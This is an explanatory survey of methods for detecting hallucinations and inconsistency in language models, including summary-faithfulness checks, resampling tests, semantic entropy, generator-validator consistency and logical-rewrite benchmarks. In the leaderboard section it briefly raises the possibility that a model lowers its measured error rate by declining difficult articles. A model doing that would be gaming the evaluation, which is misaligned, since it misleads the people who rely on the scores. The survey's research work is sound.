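Checking a summary only against its source can penalise a writer for adding a correct explanation. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and checked each claim for evidence. The table shows the average scores, roughly the percentage of claims with support, when the methods could use only the source.

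| Material | Human summaries | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Long Chinese fiction (CNNSum) | 84.3 | 78.0 |
| Research papers for a general audience (SciNews) | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| News from several articles (DiverseSumm) | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Recorded academic talks (VISTA) | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| EU law (EurLexSum) | 85.0 | 78.7 |

The human summaries scored lower only on SciNews, where writers often add background that the research paper leaves out. The models were also invited to explain technical terms in this task, but were instructed not to add outside information in the other four. When Liu and colleagues also gave the methods access to web search, the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets.

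Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against their source systematically disadvantages human writers. Their results show a clear reversal on one of five datasets, so the problem seems to depend on how much explanation the task calls for. Using web searches also changes what the score measures, because a claim can then pass without support in the source. That may be acceptable for a popular science article but not for a record of a meeting.

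### A public leaderboard

Vectara publishes a leaderboard that ranks language models by the share of their summaries that its detector, HHEM, flags as containing unsupported or contradictory information. Vectara also sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the detector as reliable. On another page, *HHEM 2.1*, the company argues against LLM judges on the grounds that using one language model to check another can create an "echo chamber".

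Vectara's leaderboard uses about 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs models to use only the article and not to infer anything. Articles that a model declines to summarise do not count towards its error rate. A model could therefore lower its error rate by declining difficult articles, so Vectara also reports how often each model answers.

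The latest figures on Vectara's page date from late 2025 and do not cover the newest models. Surprisingly, a small, inexpensive model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. More capable models may draw more inferences or add more background, which the prompt forbids, but HHEM may also be more likely to flag their style of writing.

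The articles are not public, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. HHEM flagged 3.3% of that one model's summaries, so it wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of them. This figure does not show how many errors HHEM missed, or how many false alarms it raised for other models.

Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models from an earlier version of the leaderboard with rankings from FaithBench's human labels. The leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human annotators, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. FaithJudge had an advantage in this comparison because it graded the same articles as the annotators and had their notes on other summaries.

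Error rates from different methods are even harder to compare than rankings. In Liu and colleagues' source-only test, about a quarter of the models' claims lacked support. If unsupported claims occurred independently, about 94% of summaries with ten claims would contain at least one, far more than the share that HHEM flagged for any model named above. Neither figure reliably estimates how often language models make errors in summaries, because the tests used different texts and models and an automatic checker may miss real support.

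## Contradictions between resampled sentences

Someone who asks a language model for a short biography usually has no source document to check it against, but they can ask the model for the same facts again and look for conflicts. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. Unlike the dialogue tests, this test finds contradictions that a reader would never see, because the model generates the second sentence only for the comparison.

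### A second version of each sentence

The test has five steps, shown here with ChatGPT's description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman.

1. ChatGPT writes the description, which includes "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."
2. A small program reduces this sentence to a triple and leaves the last part blank: (He; was born; _).
3. ChatGPT receives the text that came before the sentence, along with the triple, and writes a new sentence to fill the gap: "He was born in 1960."
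4. An LLM judge, here ChatGPT again, explains whether the two sentences conflict and then answers yes or no. It answers yes.
5. The judge rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail: "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

The blank keeps the second sentence on the same subject but lets the model give a different answer. With this method, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences led to a contradiction. When Mündler and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to continue the text, it often changed the subject, and the rate was 5.1%. When they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the rate was 0.2%.

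The rate of flagged contradictions depends little on random sampling. ChatGPT always wrote the second sentence at temperature 0. The judge flagged 17.4% of sentences when the original text also came from temperature 0, and 18.3% when it came from temperature 1. Even without random sampling, changing the prompt was enough to produce a different answer.

### What a contradiction proves

Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's sentences were wrong. The test needs no reference text to detect an error, because when two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false. If the sentences had agreed, they could still have been wrong, since ChatGPT could have written 1955 both times.

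A contradiction proves that at least one of the two sentences is false, but not which one. Mündler and colleagues report that both were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, but their annotators counted a sentence as false whenever they found no support for it online, so some of those sentences may be true. The proof also depends on the two sentences being about the same thing and actually conflicting, which the judge can get wrong.

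### Results for four models

Mündler and colleagues collected 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, including Homer Simpson and a season of Austrian ice hockey. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from human annotators, and the last two show how well ChatGPT did as the judge.

| Writer | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions that online text could not settle | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
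|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% |

The annotators searched Wikipedia, including articles in other languages, and then the wider web to find out whether online text could settle a contradiction. In one case they could not settle, Llama 2 said that Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg was known for his conservative views, and then that he was known for his liberal policies. A system that checks claims against retrieved documents would have no text to check these two claims against. Vicuna had the lowest share of contradictions that online text could not settle, because it often contradicted itself about basic facts that are easy to look up.

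Retrieval did reduce contradictions in a separate test on 1,500 short questions. The judge flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without retrieved text and 12.7% with it. For Llama 2, the figures were 38.0% and 21.5%. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer.

Detecting contradictions depended more on which model judged the text than on which model wrote it. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-4 had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 82.1%, but Vicuna found only 25.1% of the contradictions. In one case, Vicuna found no contradiction between a sentence saying a musician was born in Nebraska and another saying California, partly because both are US states. GPT-4 found fewer of the contradictions in its own text than ChatGPT did (65.7% against 79.7%). ChatGPT's recall was 65.4% when it answered yes or no straight away and 83.2% when it wrote an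 explanation first.

### What the revision removed

The system revises each flagged sentence up to three times and then deletes any the judge still flags. The table shows the results with ChatGPT as the judge. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so higher perplexity suggests less fluent writing.

| Writer | Contradictions removed | Sentences without a contradiction, compared with the original | Perplexity before | Rise in perplexity |
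|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 99.9% | 7.02 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT | 89.5% | 100.8% | 5.72 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.4% | 95.5% | 5.44 | 0.86 |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.7% | 95.1% | 6.82 | 1.78 |

Deleting every flagged sentence from ChatGPT's text at the start would have removed slightly more contradictions (94.8%) but kept only 89.4% of the sound sentences.

Mündler and colleagues use the middle column to measure how much information survives, but it is based on the number of sentences, regardless of the details in them. The revision removed Freeman's date of birth, but the sentence counts as a gain because it no longer leads to a contradiction. Gains like this can push a figure above 100%.

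The revision can also delete true statements. Vicuna correctly wrote that the television series *Black Mirror* began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. In its second sentence, it wrote that the series started on Netflix in 2011, and the revised text kept only the move to Netflix. Mündler and colleagues argue that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair always reduces falsehood. This is true of the pair, but a reader sees only the first sentence, which was correct here.

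The procedure also uses many tokens. Detection used 79 times as many as writing the description, and revision used 90 times as many. At 2023 prices, detection cost only about four cents per description and revision about five.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparison with whole passages

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, have the model write the whole passage 20 more times and compare each original sentence with every new passage. The most accurate of the five comparison methods they tried uses an LLM to judge whether a new passage supports the sentence. "No" counts as 1, "yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, if a biography includes the sentence "She studied in Leeds" and the judge answers "no" for 14 of the new passages and "yes" for the other 6, the sentence scores 0.7.

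The test used 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues scored methods for detecting the errors by their precision averaged over all possible cut-offs, so ranking the sentences at random would score 73.0. The LLM judge scored 93.4, and an NLI model that looked for contradictions scored 92.5. The best method using GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5. For picking out the accurate sentences, the LLM judge scored 67.1 and random ranking 27.0.

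A high score does not prove an error, because a passage that never mentions Leeds fails to support the sentence without contradicting it. True details that the model rarely includes can therefore look false. The NLI version has a similar problem because it leaves out the neutral label:

score = contradiction / (contradiction + entailment).

If the NLI model assigns probabilities of 0.95 to neutral, 0.03 to contradiction and 0.02 to entailment, the score is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, even though the passage almost certainly has no bearing on the sentence. Mündler and colleagues' blank avoids much of this problem by making the second sentence about the same fact as the first.

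Mündler and colleagues report that their method detects errors more accurately than SelfCheckGPT. But they compared it with only three of SelfCheckGPT's five versions and left out the two best, the LLM judge and the NLI model. They also object that such methods need tens of samples. In Manakul and colleagues' tests of SelfCheckGPT, the LLM judge's scores for whole passages correlated with human ratings at 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with only four.

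### Semantic entropy: the spread of meanings

For short answers, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. The model answers a question several times, and an NLI model puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The entropy of the groups is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in a group. Kuhn and colleagues weight the answers by the probabilities the model gave them. The version here just counts them, so it also works when those probabilities are not available.

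Suppose we ask a model when Freeman was born and it gives five answers: "1955", "In 1955", "He was born in 1955", "1960" and "1957".

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1955 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Born in 1960 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Born in 1957 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1** | **1.37 bits** |

If the calculation treated all five wordings as different answers, the entropy would be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples. If all five answers meant 1955, the entropy would be 0, even though 1955 is wrong. The correct year appears only once in the example, so the largest group of answers is not necessarily correct either.

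*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. It reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

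Answers in different groups do not always contradict each other. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and another was just "1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the answer as unreliable.

Resampled sentences from longer texts can be hard to compare, because a model rewriting a sentence of a biography may write about family one time and work the next. Mündler and colleagues had the same problem when they asked ChatGPT to continue a description. To avoid it, Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies into single claims, turned each claim into questions and had GPT-4 generate new answers to them.

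### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. They say it does not help with errors a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing.

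On science and trivia questions, larger Llama and Qwen models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which did not vary, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores are largely a result of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. They selected wrong answers that did not vary between samples, whereas right answers sometimes do, so the right answers could easily look less certain.

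A second model may catch some self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

### Do the results apply to current models?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Mündler and colleagues' experiment using models from 2025 or 2026. The 17.7% figure is for a version of ChatGPT from March 2023. The figure for a current model is probably lower, because the stronger models in the original experiment contradicted themselves less and larger models made fewer varying errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. If self-consistent errors have not also become rarer, resampling would now miss a larger share of errors.

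The closest evidence on stronger models is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) evaluates models on the US law school admission test, which depends more on reasoning than on factual recall. It reports that on one 77-question test, the few errors by models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recurred in all five samples. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first answer was wrong about 28 times, and the majority of its five answers was right in 18 of those cases, so resampling would have exposed most of those errors.

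Both related methods also did much worse in a newer comparison. On the benchmark used for *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines 31 signals, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 and approximations of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.58. BEACON's best result was 0.82. Semantic entropy's score may be lower than the 0.79 Farquhar and colleagues reported as much because the questions were different as because the models were.

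Resampling may also miss errors that follow other errors in a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and these later claims were almost four times as common. Once a model has written something false, the model may continue as if that were true, and with more confidence. Mündler and colleagues' test could have the same weakness, because the model is given the earlier text when it writes the second sentence. If that text is wrong, both versions may repeat the mistake and agree.

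## Whether a model accepts its own answers

Resampling misses an error that a model repeats every time. A tester can instead show the model its first answer in a separate prompt and ask whether that answer is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this kind of contradiction. The paper calls the model a generator when it answers the question and a validator when it judges the answer.

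### Pairing a question with a check

If the tester only asked whether each answer was right, a model that always said yes would score as perfectly consistent. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ask the generator in some tasks for a correct answer and a deliberately incorrect one, and the validator should accept the first and reject the second. In other tasks, the validator chooses between two options in random order.

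One of the arithmetic questions is 89,541 − 9,374. The generator gives 80,167 as the correct answer and 98,815 as the incorrect one. The table shows how the test scores each possible judgement. The last two rows use a made-up example in which the generator makes a mistake.

| Answer requested | Answer given | Validator | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80,167 | True | Yes |
| Correct | 80,167 | False | No |
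| Incorrect | 98,815 | False | Yes |
| Incorrect | 98,815 | True | No |
| Correct | 80,267 | True | Yes |
| Correct | 80,267 | False | No |

A validator that always answers "True" now scores 50%. But a validator still loses a point for detecting the error and gains one for missing it.

The other tasks include changing one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to make the result 52, and writing as a persona who disagrees with the assignment. These are the percentages of consistent pairs in June 2023.

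| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Changing an equation | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Keeping to a persona | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Trivia questions | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Rewriting in a given style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Answering harmful questions safely | – | – | 51.6 |
| **Average** | **75.8** | **79.1** | **59.9** |

Alpaca did little better than chance on four of the six tasks. The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they always gave the same stock reply.

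Some failures come from not following an instruction rather than from a conflict between two judgements. In one example, the generator is asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as a persona who supports gun control. It ignores the persona and defends the right to bear arms. The validator correctly attributes the text to a supporter of the amendment, so the pair counts as inconsistent even though the generator made the only mistake.

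### Training on the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues then kept only Alpaca's consistent pairs and fine-tuned the model on both halves of each. They used the improved model to produce new pairs and repeated the process twice. For comparison, they trained a model on all the pairs. The last two columns are plain averages of the scores for the six tasks.

| Training | Consistency | Validator's accuracy | Quality of generator's answers |
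|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 79.9% | 63.9% |
| All pairs | 63.4% | 81.1% | 64.2% |
| Consistent pairs, round 1 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 76.4% |
| Consistent pairs, round 2 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| Consistent pairs, round 3 | 94.1% | 88.4% | 73.9% |

Alpaca starts at 65.1% here because it wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks. Training did not use labelled correct answers, yet both the generator and the validator improved. This is probably because an answer is more often right when the two agree on it, so discarding the other pairs leaves better training data. If one is much stronger, the benefit goes mainly to the weaker one. On trivia, the validator's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.6% and the generator's from 66.3% to 67.5%.

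In the third round, consistency rose slightly but the generator got worse, mostly because its score for changing equations fell from 62.5% to 47.5%. The consistency of a smaller model, Alpaca-7B, rose from 61% to 82% when rewriting text, but its writing did not improve.

### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

This test covers only answers that the model produced. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores a model gave to a list of possible answers when generating them and when validating them. Google's Gemma 2 2B gave "fruit" as the most likely completion of a sentence saying what olives are a kind of, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also answered that poodles are mammals, although it gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

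Only the olive case is a contradiction. The poodle, like the golden retriever in the earlier tests of probabilities, is a mammal that people usually call a dog. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give a clearer example. Helium and oganesson are both correct when someone asks for a noble gas, but a model will name helium far more often. They therefore adjust the generator's score for how common an answer is:

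adjusted score = log p(answer when asked for a correct one) − log p(answer when asked for an incorrect one).

Suppose helium has a probability of 0.4 under the first prompt and 0.004 under the second, while oganesson has 0.001 and 0.00001. Both ratios are 100, so the two answers get the same adjusted score. Using this score to train the generator to rank answers as the validator does raised the correlation between generator and validator by up to 0.27 more than the best earlier method did.

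### Do models write better than they understand?

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models generate better than they understand, in the sense that a person who wrote as well as a model would be better than the model at recognising a good answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 datasets and, in a separate test, chose the right response from a list. Crowdworkers graded the models' responses and the human-written reference responses, and also took the multiple-choice test. On ten datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse at choosing, and on seven of those, both models did.

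Li and colleagues compare a model's judgement with its own answer, so they don't need an answer key. West and colleagues compare the model's choice with the right answer, and the model's results with people's. The two tests can therefore give different results. For example, a person and a model might both write acceptable answers 90% of the time, while the person chooses the right option 95% of the time and the model 85%. The model would fit the paradox because it writes answers as well as the person but is worse at choosing them, yet it could still accept every answer it wrote.

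The wrong options also affect the result. When choosing a summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the wrong summaries were about other subjects, but only 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries itself from altered source text, and people had written the right ones, so a preference for its own style may explain part of the drop.

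In a second kind of test, models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, draws their house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered that he did so once. West and colleagues count this as an error, but the story describes only one sketch that is definitely Bob's. They had looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so such examples can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

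They found the opposite when the instructions were precise. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether a ten-word sentence had "soft", "beach" and "math" in the required positions than at writing such a sentence.

Models can also recognise facts they fail to recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Guessing explains part of this difference, because guesses are more often right on yes-or-no questions. A model that could recall half the scores and guessed the rest would judge 75% of them correctly, which is below GPT 5.4's average of 84%.

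Davidson and colleagues also trained smaller models on invented facts and later replaced the answers. The models then gave only the new answer, but still accepted the old one when asked about it. Accepting both answers is not always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures. Music charts are a cleaner test because only one song holds each position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than to reject a random song from the top ten.

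### Twelve tests on ten recent models

Mancoridis and Hitzig's study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether a model applies a concept the same way when it generates and when it evaluates. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read questions from five existing benchmarks and named the concept behind each question, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. This produced 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases.

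There are twelve tests in three groups:

- In two tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option is correct, then tries to answer it.
- In four, it answers a question with sound, flawed or incomplete reasoning, as instructed, then judges whether the result fits the description.
- In six, it gives examples or properties of a concept, some deliberately wrong, then checks them.

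To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig use the chance adjustment introduced earlier, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all ten models, the score was 0.89 for recognising their own valid examples, 0.40 for choosing "none of the above" after rewriting a question to make that answer correct, and −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for recognising their own incomplete reasoning.

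### Consistency and medical mistakes

The medical mistakes come from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). Language models played both doctor and patient, and another model identified the doctor's mistakes and turned each into a single patient message. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The mistake is to focus on anxiety and delay urgent safety advice.

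Medical experts confirmed 215 of the mistakes, four of them duplicates. An LLM judge then checked whether other models repeated them. GPT-5.2 repeated 47% of them, GPT-4o 85% and Mistral Large 87%. These rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Proniakin and colleagues kept only cases in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had made the mistake.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these results with self-consistency on 49 medical concepts, such as triage and seizures. They had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more mistakes. Their coefficient of 1.116 means that a 0.2 rise in the consistency score multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by

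e^(0.2 × 1.116) = 1.25.

For a model that repeats 60% of the mistakes, this would be an increase to about 65%.

The evidence for this relationship is fairly weak, because a result at least this strong would occur about 3.6% of the time if there were no relationship. The pattern also appears only in comparisons between the nine models, which differ in many other ways. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66).

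The coefficient also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). In this test, a model must leave out a necessary step and then recognise that the reasoning is incomplete. A model that gives a full explanation despite the instruction, and correctly judges it complete, counts as inconsistent. If careful models do this more often, they would get lower consistency scores and might also make fewer medical mistakes.

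### Judges that approve or doubt too easily

Ten of the twelve tests end with a yes-or-no question, and "yes" is the consistent answer in all ten. A model that always said yes, and did no better than chance on the other two tests, would average 0.83. The average in the medical analysis was 0.66. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree, so some models may score as more consistent partly because they say yes more often.

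A model's tendency to find fault can also distort its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave examples with lists of true attributes, then agreed only 39% of the time that all the attributes were true. When told to include a false attribute, it always agreed that the list contained one. A model that found fault with every list would produce much the same pattern.

Other studies have found biases in both directions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that LLMs judging feedback on students' programs recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, even when "no" signals agreement.

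If half the answers were right and half were wrong, as in the arithmetic test, a judge that accepted 96% of the right answers and rejected 25% of the wrong ones would be correct only about 60% of the time.

### When disagreement is useful

A model that rejects its own wrong answer contradicts itself, but the second judgement is right and can stop the error from reaching a user. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The table compares two ways it might judge those answers.

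| | Accepts everything | Checks with some errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Consistency | 100% | 81% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 80% | 94% |

The less consistent model is much more useful as a checker, although it also rejects four right answers. A perfect checker would accept exactly the 80 right answers, so its consistency would be 80%. If a model accepts a larger share of its answers than it gets right, some of the accepted answers must be wrong.

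## Logically rewritten questions

A tester can rewrite a question so that logic determines how the answers to the two versions must relate, instead of asking the model to check its own answer. BECEL contains rewritten items for several language tasks, and CRTBench, a benchmark from July 2026, contains rewritten logic problems.

### BECEL's nineteen test sets

Jang and colleagues built BECEL's 19 test sets from seven existing datasets. SNLI and RTE contain NLI pairs. For the other five, a model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC), whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no (BoolQ), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and what a news story is about (AG News). All seven have paraphrased versions, four have negated versions and four have swapped versions. The table gives an example of each.

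| Change | Original | Altered version | Answer should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (news topic) | "… for talks on fighting the world's deadliest diseases" | "… to discuss combating the world's deadliest diseases" | Stay the same |
| Negation (same meaning as another sentence?) | "Mr Bush arrives on Tuesday …" | "Mr Bush doesn't arrive on Tuesday …" | Change |
| Swap (do two sentences mean the same?) | A sentence about a judge holding a man called Zuccarini without bail, then a shorter version of it | The shorter sentence, then the longer one | Stay the same |

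Two datasets have tests of transitivity, and two have tests of a fifth type that Jang and colleagues call additive consistency. If a model gives two texts the same label, it should give that label to the two texts joined together:

if M(x) = M(y) = c, then M(x + y) = c.

In one failure, a model rated both "Unflinchingly bleak and desperate" and a remark about a tedious film as negative, but rated the two together as positive. Such failures were rare, occurring in at most 0.8% of cases on film reviews and 4.3% on news topics for any of the fourteen models.

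Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. On most of the negation tests, models were at least as confident in their inconsistent predictions as in their consistent ones, so a user could not spot the contradictions by looking for low confidence.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

*Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) tested mid-2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on four of the seven datasets. The table compares some of the results with those of Electra-large, one of the best models in the original study. Each figure is the percentage of cases that broke the rule.

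| Test | Electra-large | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, sentence meaning | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Swap, sentence meaning | 5.3 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Negation, sentence meaning | 77.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Transitivity, word sense | 46.5 | 12.3 | 3.6 |

The newer models did worse on paraphrases and swaps but much better on negation and transitivity. Electra-large had an advantage because it was trained on each task, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 received only an instruction.

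ChatGPT's explanations could also conflict. In one example, two sentences described a man ordering pizza and soft drinks, but only one mentioned pepperoni. ChatGPT first judged that the sentences meant the same thing, explaining that "pizzas" referred to the pepperoni pizzas. When the sentences came in the opposite order, it judged that their meanings differed because the type of pizza was different.

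Jang and Lukasiewicz also had each model paraphrase the sentences itself. ChatGPT then changed its answer in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4 in 13% to 22%. In each of these cases, either the model's paraphrase changed the meaning or the model misjudged one of the versions, but the results don't show which.

The negation figures in the table overstate the number of contradictions. If a model wrongly judges that two sentences differ in meaning, it should still judge that they differ after "not" is added to one of them, but BECEL counts the unchanged answer as a failure. When Jang and Lukasiewicz counted only the pairs that the model had first judged correctly, ChatGPT's rate fell from 26.0% to 7.0% and GPT-4's from 33.5% to 7.6%. All the original pairs in this test mean the same thing, so the recalculated rate is equivalent to the conditional violation rate from the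 NLI tests.

Changing the instructions made little difference, except that GPT-4 changed its answer for 54.5% of swapped RTE pairs with one prompt and 17.0% with another. Adding two worked examples to ChatGPT's prompt usually made it less consistent; on word senses, its failures after a swap rose from 20.0% to 39.5%. Many of these figures come from samples of 200 items, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

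### Does instruction tuning help?

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* compares LLaMA 7B with ten instruction-tuned versions, each trained on a different collection of requests and responses. For the BECEL tests, all eleven models were also trained on each task.

The base model gave the same answer to 84.7% of paraphrased items, and the tuned models did so for 84.8% to 89.4%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the base model's accuracy varied by 1.6 percentage points across three wordings of the instructions, while the tuned models' varied by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The tuned models improved less evenly on ParaRel's fill-in-the-blank sentences, where three of them did about the same as the base model or slightly worse.

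The reported averages for negation need correcting because they include the word-sense task, where adding "not" to a sentence usually leaves the sense of the word unchanged. Jang and colleagues supply negated word-sense items with their data but exclude them from their own results. The 2024 study counts a changed answer on these items as a success, so it penalises models for answering correctly. Without this task, the base model averages 54.2% and the tuned models average between 54.1% and 65.4%, so the conclusion that tuning helps with negation still holds.

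It does not extend to swapped sentences. The study leaves this test, called symmetry, out of its main comparison but includes it in its detailed results. Averaged over the four datasets, the base model gave the same answer before and after the swap on 80.7% of items, and seven of the ten tuned models scored lower.

### CRTBench's families of five

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents CRTBench, which has 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewritten versions. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In the family below, every version also states that it is raining.

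| Version | Rule in the question | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, then the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
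| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The contrapositive of "if P, then Q" is "if not Q, then not P", which is true in exactly the same situations. The passive version is a control, meant to change the wording but not the logic. Some families use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B". Others rewrite quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), so that "not all" becomes "some are not".

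A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. The table gives percentages, and "reasoning" means they set the model's reasoning effort to high.

| Model | Base questions right | Consistent families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
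| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

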